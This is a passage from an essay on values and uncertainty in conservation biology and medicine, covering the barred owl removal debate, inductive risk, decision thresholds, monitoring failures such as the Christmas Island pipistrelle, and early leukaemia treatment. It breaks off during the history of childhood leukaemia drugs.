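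The experiment supports removal as a way of slowing the decline. It gives less support to the claim that removal "ought" to be done, because that would require showing that nothing else could save the rarer owl. No result could settle whether it is wrong to kill hundreds of thousands of owls for the sake of another kind of owl. Soulé's values favour the rarer species over the individual birds, but an animal welfare campaigner can accept every figure in the study and still reject the plan.

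Values can also enter advice more subtly, through the description of the situation. The advice to shoot barred owls takes the present extent of old forest as given, although governments could restrict logging further and let more forest grow old. That would be slow and might not be enough, but leaving it out is partly a decision about the timber industry. Niiniluoto noted that economic advice may likewise rest on an unstated assumption that the economic system must stay as it is. He proposed writing all the relevant values into the "if" clause. The owl norm would then begin, "If you want spotted owls to survive, don't want to restrict logging further and are willing to kill barred owls".

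### Medicine's quieter goal

In a trial in Vienna, Hentschel and colleagues (1993) treated 104 patients who had both duodenal ulcers, which form just beyond the stomach, and an infection with the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori*. All received a drug that reduces stomach acid. Half also took two antibiotics, and the rest took placebos. Among patients whose ulcers healed, the ulcers returned within a year in 8 per cent of those who had taken antibiotics and 86 per cent of the others.

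The corresponding technical norm is that if you want to stop a duodenal ulcer coming back, and the patient carries the bacterium, you should give antibiotics. The trial tests the causal part, and similar relapse rates in the two groups would have counted heavily against it. Being free of ulcers is a chosen goal, but hardly anyone disputes it, so doctors leave it out and say "give antibiotics". Other values are involved too, since antibiotics can make patients sick and heavy use encourages resistant bacteria, but most people with a bleeding ulcer will accept those risks.

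Niiniluoto noted that medicine's habit of leaving out the "if" causes trouble when people deny that a condition is a disease. The American Psychiatric Association classified homosexuality as a mental disorder until 1973. Trials could show whether a supposed treatment changed anyone, but not whether there was anything to treat. The goal of health is therefore less neutral than it looks. It still causes fewer disputes than the goal of conservation, largely because the patient usually shares the doctor's aim and can refuse treatment. Many people have claims on a forest, and most of them never consented to what conservationists do there.

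Medicine also shows that a field can fail at its practical goal for a long time and still count as a field. The philosopher Alex Broadbent argued in *Philosophy of Medicine* (2019) that medicine's goal is to cure and prevent disease, but its core competence is understanding and predicting it. Doctors cured very little for most of history. If a profession must be reasonably good at its core business, and medicine's core business were curing, then most past doctors would not have been practising medicine. Broadbent thought they must have been good at something else, most likely understanding disease. Anatomists and physiologists worked out the circulation of the blood and the functions of many organs long before this knowledge produced many cures.

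The main objection is that doctors of the past were not much good at understanding disease either. Fuller (2021) points out in *Demarcating and Judging Medicine* that European physicians deferred for almost two thousand years to texts attributed to Hippocrates, which explained illness by imbalances in bodily fluids. Broadbent replied that an inquiry can make progress while most of its current claims are false, but Fuller doubts that medicine made much progress before the Renaissance. He proposes that the core business of medicine is what doctors do, whether or not they do it well, which includes trying to treat people and trying to understand and predict disease.

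Fuller's version seems better, partly because it allows for bad doctors. If understanding disease is part of the definition of a doctor, someone who is hopeless at it is not a doctor at all. As he admits, his version does not explain why patients kept paying for treatments that didn't work. But neither philosopher finds any conflict between trying to cure people and trying to find out why they are ill, and a doctor can succeed at one and fail at the other. The same is true of conservation biologists, who know that a fungus has driven declines in frogs on several continents but still have no general way to rid wild populations of it.

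### For nature or for people?

The most public quarrel about conservation's values began with two ecologists, Michelle Marvier and Peter Kareiva, who was then chief scientist of The Nature Conservancy, a large American conservation organisation. *What Is Conservation Science?* (Kareiva and Marvier 2012) reprinted Soulé's postulates and proposed replacements. Kareiva and Marvier thought the main fault of his framework was its neglect of human well-being, which they made a key goal of the field alongside biodiversity. They said they wanted to add a practical argument, that people depend on ecosystems for clean water, food and protection from storms, without undermining the ethical case for protecting species. They also objected to creating parks by moving people off their land.

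Niiniluoto observed that experts who recommend different policies may disagree about the goal, the present situation or what causes what. Kareiva and Marvier disagreed with Soulé about all three.

On the present situation, they argued that no part of nature remains untouched by people and that public support for conservation was falling. The share of Gallup poll respondents who would put the environment before economic growth fell from 61 per cent in 1984 to 36 per cent in 2011. On causes, they argued that nature often recovers from severe damage. Puerto Rico lost nearly all its forest but kept most of its forest birds, which found refuge in coffee plantations until the trees grew back.

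Several of their recommendations to conservationists are technical norms that leave out the "if" clause. For example, they urged conservationists to work with companies. Whether this saves more forest than opposing companies is a causal question, and the answer could persuade someone who cares only about wild animals. Their demand that conservation respect human rights is different, because they would presumably hold to it even if evicting villagers helped tigers.

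Another of their examples shows how a value can affect a factual claim. They wrote that Bikini Atoll, where the United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1954, now has a greater diversity of corals than before. Their source, a survey by Richards and colleagues (2008), found 183 species where an earlier survey had recorded 126. But Richards and colleagues also concluded that 28 of the original species had probably disappeared, more than half of which live only in lagoons. Someone who values the number of species may call this a recovery, while someone who values the original community may call it a partial loss. Either of them can check the counts, but the counts alone do not determine what to call the result.

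Soulé replied in an editorial, *The “New Conservation”* (2013). He objected to the movement's goal, which he said was to replace conservation based on biological diversity with a programme of economic growth or humanitarian aid, and argued that the movement therefore "does not deserve to be labeled conservation". He also disputed the causal claim that people who become better off will grow fonder of nature and protect it. He doubted that the benefits of development would trickle down to other species, and asked whether reserves designed for people's benefit would have room for lions, crocodiles and other animals that people find inconvenient.

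Other critics, Greenwald, Dellasala and Terborgh (2013), wrote in *Nothing New in Kareiva and Marvier* that the new programme misrepresented both Soulé's article and the field. They had a point, since Soulé had told park planners in 1985 to consider indigenous peoples and the local economy. But he had not made human well-being one of the field's goals, which is what Kareiva and Marvier wanted. Kareiva and Marvier replied in *Shared Conservation Goals But Differing Views* (2013) that their article mainly described how the field had developed and did not prescribe what it should become. This is hard to accept, because the original article's abstract says which strategies conservationists must promote.

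According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the ecologist Daniel Doak and his colleagues raised a sharper objection. They argued that someone who cared only about human well-being should give their money to Oxfam, not The Nature Conservancy. Kareiva and Marvier wanted to benefit both people and biodiversity, so the objection doesn't refute them, but it does show where their programme is incomplete. Protecting a mangrove swamp can shelter a village from storms and also save the swamp's wildlife. But when a rare snail lives in a valley that would make a good reservoir, the two goals conflict, and the advice to maximise both benefits gives a planner no way to choose between them.

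In 2014, Heather Tallis and Jane Lubchenco, with 238 other signatories, called in *Nature* for an end to the infighting among conservationists. They wanted the field to accept both intrinsic and practical reasons for protecting nature, and to include more women and more people from different cultures and backgrounds, since a few voices, mostly men's, had dominated the argument. Their proposal works well for deciding who belongs in the field, because a field can admit people with different motives, but it helps less with the case of the snail, where those people may want different things.

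The quarrel also represented conservationists rather poorly. *The global conservation movement is diverse but not divided* (Sandbrook, Fisher and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 9,264 conservationists from 149 countries about what to conserve, why and how. It identified three independent dimensions of opinion, so a respondent's score on one did little to predict their score on another. Two were widely popular: support for conservation that benefits and involves local people, and support for a science-led approach that protects nature for its own sake. The third, support for using markets and corporations, was more contentious. Many people could therefore agree with Soulé about the worth of species and with Kareiva and Marvier about the rights of villagers.

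Sandbrook and colleagues found no separate camps among conservationists, although opinions varied with age, gender, education, career stage and continent. The University of Leeds' *Conservationists share core aims, but major rifts remain* (2019) reports that women, and people from Africa and South America, leaned towards the people-centred approach, while men and North Americans tended to favour the science-led one. The sample was skewed towards Europe and North America, so worldwide support for the people-centred approach may be higher than the survey found. It is also easier to support both wildlife and villagers in a questionnaire than when their interests conflict in practice.

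### Values in the vocabulary

Soulé listed his values openly, but the fisheries scientist Robert Lackey was more worried about values that readers don't notice. In a 2007 article on science and policy advocacy, he objected to scientists' use of words such as "degraded", "improved" and "healthy" for ecosystems. If a dam turns a river into a lake, salmon decline and some other fish thrive. A scientist who reports that the habitat has "degraded", rather than changed, expresses a preference for the salmon, and a reader may mistake this preference for something the scientist measured.

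The philosopher Carlos Santana made a related complaint about the word "biodiversity" in *Save the Planet: Eliminate Biodiversity* (2014). Biologists use it for the variety of genes, species and ecosystems, among other things, and Santana argued that these do not vary together closely enough to be treated as one quantity. He thought the word mostly stands in for whatever people find valuable in nature, much of which isn't diversity at all. For example, a herd of caribou crossing the tundra is impressive because there are so many of the same animal. Santana wanted conservation biologists to drop the term, or at least use it much less, and to name what they are trying to protect.

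Dropping every loaded word would be difficult. Biologists often define an "invasive" species as one that comes from elsewhere and does harm, and someone has to decide what counts as harm. But the word is useful, because most newcomers are fairly harmless and managers want to know which ones aren't. The philosopher Anna Alexandrova (2018) used the name "mixed claims" for empirical claims that include a term whose definition depends on a value. Her examples came mainly from research on human well-being, where researchers can hardly say what makes people's lives go better without some idea of a good life. She thought researchers could make such claims, but should state the value, check whether people dispute it and, if they do, discuss the definition with those it affects.

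The case for declaring values fits conservation well, because the Society for Conservation Biology's code of ethics openly asks members to promote appreciation of biodiversity. But a declaration at the front of a paper doesn't help much if the reader cannot tell how the value affected the result. It helps much more if researchers also publish the plain measurements. A reader who objects to the word "degraded" can then look up how many salmon there were before and after the dam and form their own opinion.

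Conservation biologists have not settled how much advocacy belongs in their papers. *The Battle for the Soul of Conservation Science* (2015), by the journalist Keith Kloor, recounts how *Conservation Biology* fired its editor in 2012 after she tried to remove advocacy statements from research papers, which prompted accusations of political interference. Removing a sentence that urges governments to protect a forest makes the author's preference harder to see, but it doesn't change how that preference may have influenced the choice of data.

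The political scientist Roger Pielke proposed a different answer in *The Honest Broker* (2007). He didn't mind scientists campaigning openly, but he objected to "stealth" advocates, who claim to be reporting the science while using it to advance a policy. Where people disagree about values and the facts are uncertain, he wanted some experts to act as honest brokers, who set out the range of options and their likely consequences and leave the choice to others. He thought a committee with varied views could usually do this best.

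In the owl case, such a committee would describe the likely results of shooting barred owls, protecting more forest, doing both and doing nothing. This is more useful to a government than a single recommendation, and fairer to people who don't share Soulé's values. Values still affect the result, because somebody has to decide which options to list and which consequences to estimate. A committee that counted spotted owls and timber jobs but ignored the suffering of wounded birds would have made a moral choice. A varied committee is more likely to notice the omission, and if the list is published, outsiders can at least object to what it leaves out.

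### Where values stop a claim from failing

Most philosophers of science now accept that some practical and moral values have a proper place in research, but they disagree more about how far those values may go. In *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), Heather Douglas distinguished between two roles. Values play a direct role when they are themselves a reason for a decision, such as to study owls or to refuse a cruel experiment. They play an indirect role when they help a scientist decide how much evidence is enough, given the harm a mistake would do. Douglas allowed the indirect role throughout research but ruled out the direct role in deciding what the evidence shows. On this view, a biologist's love of spotted owls can be a reason to study them, but not a reason to report that removal works.

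Douglas's rule leaves findings open to refutation, because caring about owls cannot substitute for evidence that they are there. Choosing a topic does not determine the result. Neither does defining a term, if the definition is public and stays fixed once the results come in. Others may dislike a biologist's decision to define a healthy river as one with plenty of salmon, but a count can still show that a river has too few to meet that definition.

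The philosophers Kevin Elliott and Daniel McKaughan (2014) argued that practical aims may sometimes outweigh accuracy. Agencies often need a quick and cheap method, and may reasonably prefer a rough assessment of a wetland to a detailed one that would arrive too late. This seems right for a field with deadlines. Elliott and McKaughan added that scientists should make clear what purpose they are accepting the method for. A rough method can still be refuted if somebody can compare it with a careful survey of a few of the same sites, and if users don't start treating its results as the best available account of the wetland.

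Daniel Steel, one of the philosophers who want truth to keep its priority, uses Henrik Ibsen's play *An Enemy of the People* to show what can go wrong when it doesn't. In the play, a doctor discovers that the baths his town depends on for income are contaminated, and the townspeople turn on him because acting on the finding would ruin them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia explains, Steel worries that a community that ranks its other goals above truth has no protection against this, because if an activity that serves those goals does serious harm, the community has a reason not to find out.

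A conservation organisation could get into the same position with a popular reserve that raises money but doesn't help the species it is meant to protect. Its staff could report the area protected or the number of visitors, and stop counting the animals, without falsifying anything. Similarly, an agency that judged its protection of spotted owls by how many barred owls it shot could meet its target every year while the spotted owls died out.

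## How much evidence is enough to act on?

Biologists who don't let their wishes affect how they judge the evidence still have to decide when they have enough of it. Nobody can prove beyond all doubt that a drug is safe or that a porpoise is dying out, so people have to decide whether to act without being certain. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that how much evidence we should demand depends on how bad it would be to be wrong.

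Rudner took his examples from factories. An inspector should be very sure before accepting that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, because a mistake could kill people. The inspector can accept weaker evidence that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner thought the same reasoning applied to every hypothesis, since evidence never verifies one completely. He argued that accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job. Because this requires judging how serious a mistake would be, he concluded that scientists have to make ethical judgements as part of their job.

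"Inductive risk" is philosophers' term for the risk of harm from accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one. If the claim is that a chemical causes cancer, the first error is a false alarm and the second is a missed effect. With any given test, scientists can make false alarms rarer only by missing more real effects. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, describes the consequences of this trade-off in animal tests of dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants. Too many false alarms lead to needlessly strict rules that cost industry money, while too many missed effects lead to lax rules that damage public health.

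### Should scientists report only probabilities?

In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), Richard Jeffrey accepted much of Rudner's reasoning but drew the opposite conclusion. He argued that if accepting a hypothesis requires judging how serious an error would be, scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses at all. They should work out how probable each one is and leave the decision to whoever has to act.

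His main reason was that one claim can have many uses. Suppose a test makes it highly probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. That may be good enough for inoculating pet monkeys but not children, and the claim itself doesn't determine who will get the vaccine. A scientific law bears on far more decisions than a claim about one batch of vaccine, so no single standard of proof could suit them all.

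Rudner anticipated this objection. He replied that a scientist who reports a probability of 90 per cent has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 90 per cent, and so has made a value judgement. This does not seem to follow, because people can be fairly confident of something without first deciding that they have enough evidence about their own confidence. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed, but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise governments.

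Douglas has a better answer to Jeffrey. She argues that scientists take inductive risks long before anyone calculates a probability. Her main example is a 1978 study in which Dow Chemical toxicologists gave rats dioxin for two years. Regulators relied on it heavily. Pathologists have evaluated the same slides of female rats' livers three times and counted different numbers of tumours each time. In 1990, seven pathologists used a new classification that was meant to be clearer, still could not agree, and settled the matter by majority vote.

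How pathologists classify borderline growths affects how dangerous dioxin appears. Treating them all as harmless misses some cancers and understates the risk, while treating them all as cancer overstates it. To guard against bias, researchers usually hide from pathologists which animals received which dose, but here the two higher doses had visibly damaged the livers, so pathologists could infer the dose from the slides. The choice of how to classify growths had practical effects, since Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after the 1990 count. An official who receives only a final probability cannot see or reverse these choices.

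Jeffrey's defenders could say the pathologists should have published the results under both readings. That would work well for one doubtful choice, but a long study involves dozens, and few officials would read the results for every combination. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019) similarly argue in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values* that research involves trade-offs that no formal method can resolve. They are replying to Brian MacGillivray, who wants risk assessment to stay free of values.

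Advisers also have to put their results into a form that other people can use. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, for example, calls an outcome "likely" if its probability is at least 66 per cent and "very likely" if it is at least 90 per cent. A scientist whose estimate is between 85 and 92 per cent has to choose between the two terms, and may reasonably consider which misunderstanding would do more harm.

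Jeffrey was still right that different people need different standards of proof. A probability is more useful to them than a verdict, provided the scientist also explains how they handled the doubtful slides.

### A threshold for action

Someone who has a probability still needs a way to decide whether it is high enough to act on. Jeffrey compared this decision to trying the ice on a lake. Unlike a gambler, who can stake a little or a lot, a skater can't choose how much to risk. The skater has to multiply the value of an afternoon's skating and the harm of a soaking by their respective probabilities, then compare the results.

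The same calculation works for a threat. Let *p* be the probability that the threat is real, and *L* the loss if it is real and nobody acts. Acting costs *C* whether or not the threat is real. The action's effectiveness, *e*, is the fraction of the loss it prevents.

If nobody acts, the expected loss is *pL*. If somebody acts, they pay *C* and still face the part of the loss that the action fails to prevent, which makes a total of *C* + *p*(1 − *e*)*L*. Acting is better when

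*C* + *p*(1 − *e*)*L* < *pL*,

which simplifies to

*p* > *C*/(*eL*).

Suppose that protecting a lake costs 2 units, that losing its fish would cost 50, and that protection would prevent half the loss. Protection is worthwhile if the chance that the fish are in danger is above 2/(0.5 × 50), or 8 per cent. It therefore makes sense to protect the lake even if there is a 90 per cent chance that the fish are not in danger.

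Acting on an 8 per cent chance that a lake is in trouble is less reckless than it sounds. Suppose there are a hundred such lakes. Protecting them all costs 200 units. About eight are in trouble, and protection saves 25 units at each of them, which also comes to 200. At this threshold the policy breaks even, although about 92 of the 100 alarms are false. An agency that acts sensibly on serious threats should therefore expect many false alarms, and critics who count only those will think it incompetent.

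The threshold also depends on how well the action works, which people tend to forget when they argue about whether a threat is real. If protection prevented only a tenth of the loss, the threshold would rise to 40 per cent. If it prevented less than 4 per cent of the loss, it wouldn't be worth buying even if the threat were certain.

### Declines that surveys cannot detect

Scientists do not usually set their standard of proof this way. By convention, most call a result "statistically significant" if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5 per cent of the time. This limits false alarms to about one in twenty when there is no real effect, but it does not limit how often tests miss real effects. That depends on a test's statistical power, the probability that it will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real.

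In the dioxin study, each dose group contained 50 female rats. Douglas points out that a dose that caused cancer in an extra 1 per cent of animals would have escaped notice. There would have been about a 60 per cent chance that it caused no extra cancers in the group. Among a million people, an extra 1 per cent would be 10,000 cancers. Using more animals would reduce both false positives and false negatives, but a two-year study of 200 rats already cost about $3 million.

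Conservation biologists also can't get a larger sample when few animals are left. In *The Uses of Statistical Power in Conservation Biology* (1993), Barbara Taylor and Tim Gerrodette calculated how likely surveys were to detect a decline in the northern spotted owl and in the vaquita, a small porpoise that lives only in the northern Gulf of California. Earlier researchers had found no significant decline in the owls and concluded that the population was stable. Taylor and Gerrodette calculated that if the owls had been declining by 4 per cent a year, the chance of detecting it was at most 64 per cent, and probably closer to 13 per cent.

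A population that shrinks by 4 per cent a year halves in 17 years, so missing such a decline would matter. Suppose someone had thought, before the analysis, that the owls were equally likely to be stable or declining at that rate. If the test had 13 per cent power and a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, finding no significant decline should have lowered their probability of a decline from 50 per cent to about 48 per cent. Even with 64 per cent power, it would have fallen only to about 27 per cent. Both figures are far above the threshold in the lake example.

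For the vaquita, Taylor and Gerrodette found that the statistical power to detect a decline falls as the population shrinks. Observers on a survey ship see fewer animals, so each estimate is less certain and a real decline is harder to distinguish from chance. A 1997 survey estimated the population at 567, with a margin of error from 177 to 1,073. The estimate for 2008 was 245, less than half the 1997 figure but still within its margin of error. By the time a decline is large enough to be obvious, there may be too few animals left to save the species.

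Taylor and Gerrodette concluded that nobody should have to detect a decline before protecting a rare species. I think this is right for the vaquita, because its small range and its deaths in fishing nets were evidence of danger regardless of the counts. This doesn't mean that every rare species is in decline. When a survey has little power to detect a decline, failing to find one is only weak evidence that the population is stable, and it isn't evidence that the population is declining.

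Agencies can also raise a survey's power by tolerating more false alarms, for example by treating a result as a warning even if chance would produce it 20 per cent of the time. This is sensible if a false alarm means a year of unnecessary patrols, but less so if it means closing a fishery permanently.

### When is it worth waiting for more research?

The threshold applies to someone who must choose now, but people can often wait and learn more. Whether they should wait depends on the value of information, which is how much the expected outcome improves if they reduce an uncertainty before choosing. The expected value of perfect information is the expected improvement from removing the uncertainty altogether, and no study can be worth more than that.

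Suppose a species is declining and biologists suspect the cause is either disease (probability 0.6) or habitat loss (0.4). Managers can afford captive breeding or habitat protection, but not both. The species' chance of survival depends on the cause.

| Action | If the cause is disease (0.6) | If the cause is habitat loss (0.4) | Expected chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captive breeding | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.58 |
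| Habitat protection | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.50 |
| Whichever suits the true cause | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.74 |

If the managers have to choose today, they should choose captive breeding, which gives a chance of 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.58. If they could learn the cause first, they would choose captive breeding if it was disease and habitat protection if it was habitat loss, and the chance would be 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.74. The expected value of perfect information is the difference, 0.16.

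That is a large improvement, so a free study that revealed the cause at once would be worth having. But the species may die out during the study. If the chance of that is *d*, waiting gives a survival chance of (1 − *d*) × 0.74, which is better than 0.58 only if *d* is below about 22 per cent. If the species has a 10 per cent chance of dying out each year, the risk is 19 per cent over a two-year study and 27 per cent over a three-year study, so only the two-year study is worth waiting for.

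Real studies are also imperfect. If this one identified the right cause only 80 per cent of the time, following its advice would give a survival chance of 0.66. It would be worth half as much as a perfect study, and the managers should accept no more than about a 12 per cent risk of losing the species while they waited. If captive breeding were the better choice whatever the cause, knowing the cause would have no value for this decision.

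In *Delaying conservation actions for improved knowledge* (2009), Hedley Grantham and colleagues used a more realistic setting to study how long planners should wait before protecting land. They used a decade of records on proteas, a group of flowering shrubs, from South Africa's Protea Atlas. In their simulations, planners began with no information about where the proteas grew and learned more each year, while development destroyed habitat. Over 20 years, surveying for more than two years before protecting land rarely improved the results. Planners who surveyed for too long could do worse than if they had skipped the survey and used an existing habitat map.

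The two-year figure applies to these plants and these rates of habitat loss, and should not become a general rule. The Wildlife Society's *When learning ends and action begins* reports on a model that researchers tested on the koala and the northern abalone, a sea snail. In the model, the best learning period was shorter when threats were high and longer when habitat was disappearing slowly.

Managers may also have reasons to wait that have little to do with uncertainty. Iacona, Possingham and Bode (2017), in *Waiting can be an optimal conservation strategy, even in a crisis discipline*, studied when to spend money on restoring forest for birds in South Australia and Paraguay. Conservation projects often have to spend their funds as soon as they arrive, but waiting lets the money earn interest and gives staff time to learn and build capacity. In both places, the best plan in the model involved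 substantial delays, and it achieved more than immediate spending in less time overall. This is a good argument against treating all delay as negligence, but it depends on managers putting the time to use and on the birds declining slowly enough for the later work to catch up.

### The bat that was monitored to extinction

The Christmas Island pipistrelle was a bat weighing about 3.5 grams, found only on a small Australian island in the Indian Ocean. *Acting fast helps avoid extinction* (Martin, Nally and colleagues, 2012) traces how the government failed to save it from extinction. The bat was common until 1984, but surveys in 1994 and 1998 showed a marked decline. Nobody knew the cause, although biologists suspected invasive species and perhaps disease. A recovery plan in 2004 called for monitoring and for research into the threats. By 2006, biologists knew from the monitoring that the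 population had fallen by more than 80 per cent between 1994 and 2005.

Scientists then urged the environment minister to capture the remaining bats as insurance while others worked out what was killing them. In January 2009, when perhaps only 20 were left, a study concluded that biologists knew enough to try captive breeding, because people had kept related bats for over 40 years. It predicted that without an immediate rescue the species would be gone by June. The minister recommended a trial on a similar species and set up an expert group, which advised on 28 June that a rescue should start as soon as practicable. The government agreed on 1 July.

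The attempt to save the Christmas Island bat came too late. According to Scientific American's *Last chance to save the Christmas Island bat fails*, eight scientists and a group of volunteers spent four weeks on the island without catching a bat. The minister, Peter Garrett, said the bats had learned to avoid traps. A detector recorded the last call on 26 August 2009.

According to the earlier calculations, the government was waiting for the wrong information. By 2006 there was little doubt that the bat was in danger. Nobody knew why it was declining, but captive breeding could start without that knowledge, because its purpose was to keep some bats alive until someone found the cause. The cause would have mattered a great deal later, when it was time to release them. The important uncertainty was whether the bats would breed in captivity, which more monitoring of wild bats could not resolve.

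Martin and colleagues concede that the species may have been doomed anyway. They also accept that the government could have decided to let it go extinct and spend the money on other species. They object that the government never openly made that decision either.

Martin and colleagues compare the pipistrelle with the orange-bellied parrot, whose recovery team learned in March 2010 that the bird would probably die out in the wild within three to five years. The team decided to strengthen the captive population, and work began within a day. Martin and colleagues credit the team's leadership and authority, and a recovery plan that specified how to act on monitoring results. But the parrot team was taking much less of a risk, because keepers had been breeding the bird since 1986 and already had about 170. Some of these researchers had also worked on the two species, including Lindy Lumsden, whose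 warnings about the bat went unheeded. That gave them good access to the facts and a stake in how people remember the events.

Their practical proposal is still sound. A monitoring plan should specify in advance what action each result will lead to, because otherwise officials can use each new count as a reason to ask for another.

Brown, Tambyah and colleagues (2022), in *Choosing optimal trigger points for ex situ, in toto conservation*, tried to calculate when managers should take a whole species into captivity. In their model, managers start by protecting the animals in the wild and assume an even chance that this will work in the coming year. They lower their estimate to one in five after three years without success, and to one in ten after eight. They also learn how fast the population is falling. Eventually the chance that protection will work no longer justifies the risk of waiting.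 For the pipistrelle, the best time for capture in the model was six years before the population reached zero.

Brown and colleagues show that the right moment to act depends on how long managers have already tried and failed, as well as on how many animals remain. Relying on a single population figure, such as "act when there are fewer than 100", would therefore be a mistake, even though it would be simpler.

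### When action cannot be undone

Their model's result for Australia's northern hairy-nosed wombat was much less reassuring. Its recommendation was to capture the whole population in 1985, the same year the wombats began to recover in the wild. Doing so would have been unnecessary and expensive.

Capture can also cause the extinction it is meant to prevent. In 1924, government scientists in South Australia tried to take the last 14 known toolache wallabies into captivity. They accidentally killed ten during the move and released the other four, and the species had died out by 1939. For illustration, Brown and colleagues assumed that capture had a 75 per cent chance of success for all four species they examined. Under that assumption, the best choice in their model was to capture the vaquita in 2006. A team tried this in 2017 but gave up after it had to release the first porpoise because of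 stress and the second died within hours. The 75 per cent figure was probably much too high for the vaquita.

In the threshold formula, *C* can include the expected harm from acting, but people often include only the money spent. An irreversible action also prevents people from changing course when they learn more, whereas a temporary fishing ban can end if it proves unnecessary. This favours reversible actions, even when they are somewhat less effective.

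A harder problem is that *L* and *C* may have no common unit. The cost of banning nets in the Gulf of California falls on fishing families, while the extinction of the vaquita would be a loss to people all over the world and, in Soulé's view, a loss even if nobody minded. Malavasi argues that decisions like this need deliberation that goes beyond calculation. The formula can still help by showing what people have to deliberate about. If a threat has an even chance of being real and the action would prevent half the loss, acting is worthwhile when the loss is more than four times as bad as the cost, and people may disagree about whether it is.

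### When nobody knows the probabilities

Sometimes nobody can defend a figure for *p* either. Robust decision methods are ways to find a choice with acceptable results under a wide range of assumptions, even if it isn't the best under any one of them. In the table above, captive breeding is the better choice whenever disease is more likely than habitat loss. The managers therefore only need to be confident that the probability of disease is more than 0.5, not that it is exactly 0.6.

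In *Robust Decision-Making under Severe Uncertainty for Conservation Management* (2005), Helen Regan and colleagues applied a method of this kind, information-gap theory, to an earlier analysis of how to save the Sumatran rhinoceros. They asked how far the analysis's probabilities and values could be wrong before its recommendation changed, and found that allowing for these errors could lead to a different choice. The method is useful, but somebody still has to decide what result would be acceptable and which errors are worth considering.

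Another method ignores probabilities and chooses the action with the least bad worst case. The statistician Abraham Wald developed a rule of this kind, known as minimax. In the table, it favours captive breeding, whose worst result is a survival chance of 0.4, compared with 0.3 for habitat protection. Jeffrey called the rule a counsel of extreme pessimism. It would still favour captive breeding if habitat protection offered chances of 0.39 and 0.95, giving up a possible 0.95 chance to raise the worst case by only 0.01.

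Precautionary rules are less exact. In the best-known one, the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted in 1992, says that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The rule doesn't specify how much evidence is enough, and because the measures must be cost-effective, someone still has to compare costs with benefits.

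Stronger versions of the precautionary principle require anyone proposing a risky activity to show that it is safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that such rules forbid everything if applied consistently, because regulation and inaction also carry risks. A strong precautionary rule could forbid both capturing the pipistrelles, because they might die in captivity, and leaving them where they were. The principle is a clear guide mainly when the possible harm is severe and permanent and the action to prevent it is cheap and reversible. A temporary halt to logging fits those conditions better than catching the last 20 bats does.

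### Compared with what?

Precaution has been especially contentious in the debate over managed relocation, the practice of moving a species to a place where it has never lived because its own habitat is becoming unsuitable. Anthony Ricciardi and Daniel Simberloff made a serious case against it in *Assisted colonization is not a viable conservation strategy* (2009), arguing that biologists cannot reliably predict how an introduced species will affect its new ecosystem. For example, people introduced red squirrels to Newfoundland in the 1960s, and the squirrels probably contributed to the collapse of a local crossbill population by eating the cones it depended on.

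Supporters reply that assessors often measure the risks of moving a species against present conditions or a past state of the ecosystem, when they should measure them against what is likely to happen if nobody moves it. This biases the assessment toward inaction before anyone has looked at the evidence.

A hypothetical butterfly species has a 60 per cent chance of dying out by 2070 if it stays on its mountain. Moving some of the butterflies would halve this risk to 30 per cent, but would carry a 5 per cent chance of harming other insects at the new site. If the move is compared with today, when the species is still alive, rather than with what is likely to happen by 2070 without it, it seems only to add a risk. This amounts to leaving *pL*, the expected loss from doing nothing, out of the threshold formula. With no loss to prevent, even a very small drawback is enough to rule out the move.

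Assessors must still decide whether to move the butterfly after correcting the comparison. A 5 per cent chance of harm could be too high if the insects at the new site are rare, or if nobody could remove the butterflies afterwards. The new site will also change, and some of its insects may disappear by 2070 whether or not the butterflies arrive. Assessors therefore need forecasts for both the current site and the new site, and they will usually know less about the new site.

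## How did cancer treatment advance without a settled theory of cancer?

Doctors who treat cancer have also had to act on incomplete knowledge, but they often learn within a few years whether a treatment worked. Their best record is in acute lymphoblastic leukaemia, the most common childhood cancer, in which immature white blood cells crowd out healthy cells in the bone marrow. In the early 1940s the disease killed almost every child who had it, usually within months. The five-year survival rate for patients under 20 is now 92 per cent, according to *Future perspectives on novel CAR-T therapeutics beyond CD19 and BCMA in onco-hematology*. Doctors made most of this progress without knowing what turns a healthy blood cell into a leukaemic one.

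### Folic acid and its opposite

The James Lind Library's *Observations of unprecedented remissions following novel treatment for acute leukemia in children* describes how the first useful drug came out of a mistake. In the 1940s, animal studies suggested that folic acid, a vitamin, might shrink tumours. Sidney Farber, a pathologist at the children's hospital in Boston, and his colleagues gave it to 90 patients with advanced cancers and found that it made leukaemia progress faster. Farber inferred that a drug that blocked folic acid might slow the disease. Chemists at the American Cyanamid Company made several such drugs. In December 1947, Farber's team began giving one of them, aminopterin, to a critically ill eight-year-old boy, who was in remission four months later.

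Farber's 1948 report covered 16 children, ten of whom had temporary remissions. The drug caused mouth ulcers and internal bleeding. Farber had no control group, but bias was unlikely to explain such a large change. In a review of more than 200 untreated children from the period, median survival was 3.9 months from the first symptom.

Farber knew a little about the mechanism, namely that folic acid helps new blood cells form. This suggested what to try, but it was equally consistent with the treatment that made patients worse, and it did not explain why the cells had become leukaemic.

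### Several drugs at once

By the early 1950s doctors also had steroids and mercaptopurine, a drug that Gertrude Elion and George Hitchings had designed to interfere with DNA synthesis. The American Society of Hematology's *Curing Pediatric Acute Lymphocytic Leukemia* (2008) recounts that each drug helped for a while, until the leukaemia became resistant and the child died. Because few hospitals saw many cases, researchers formed two cooperative groups to test treatments.

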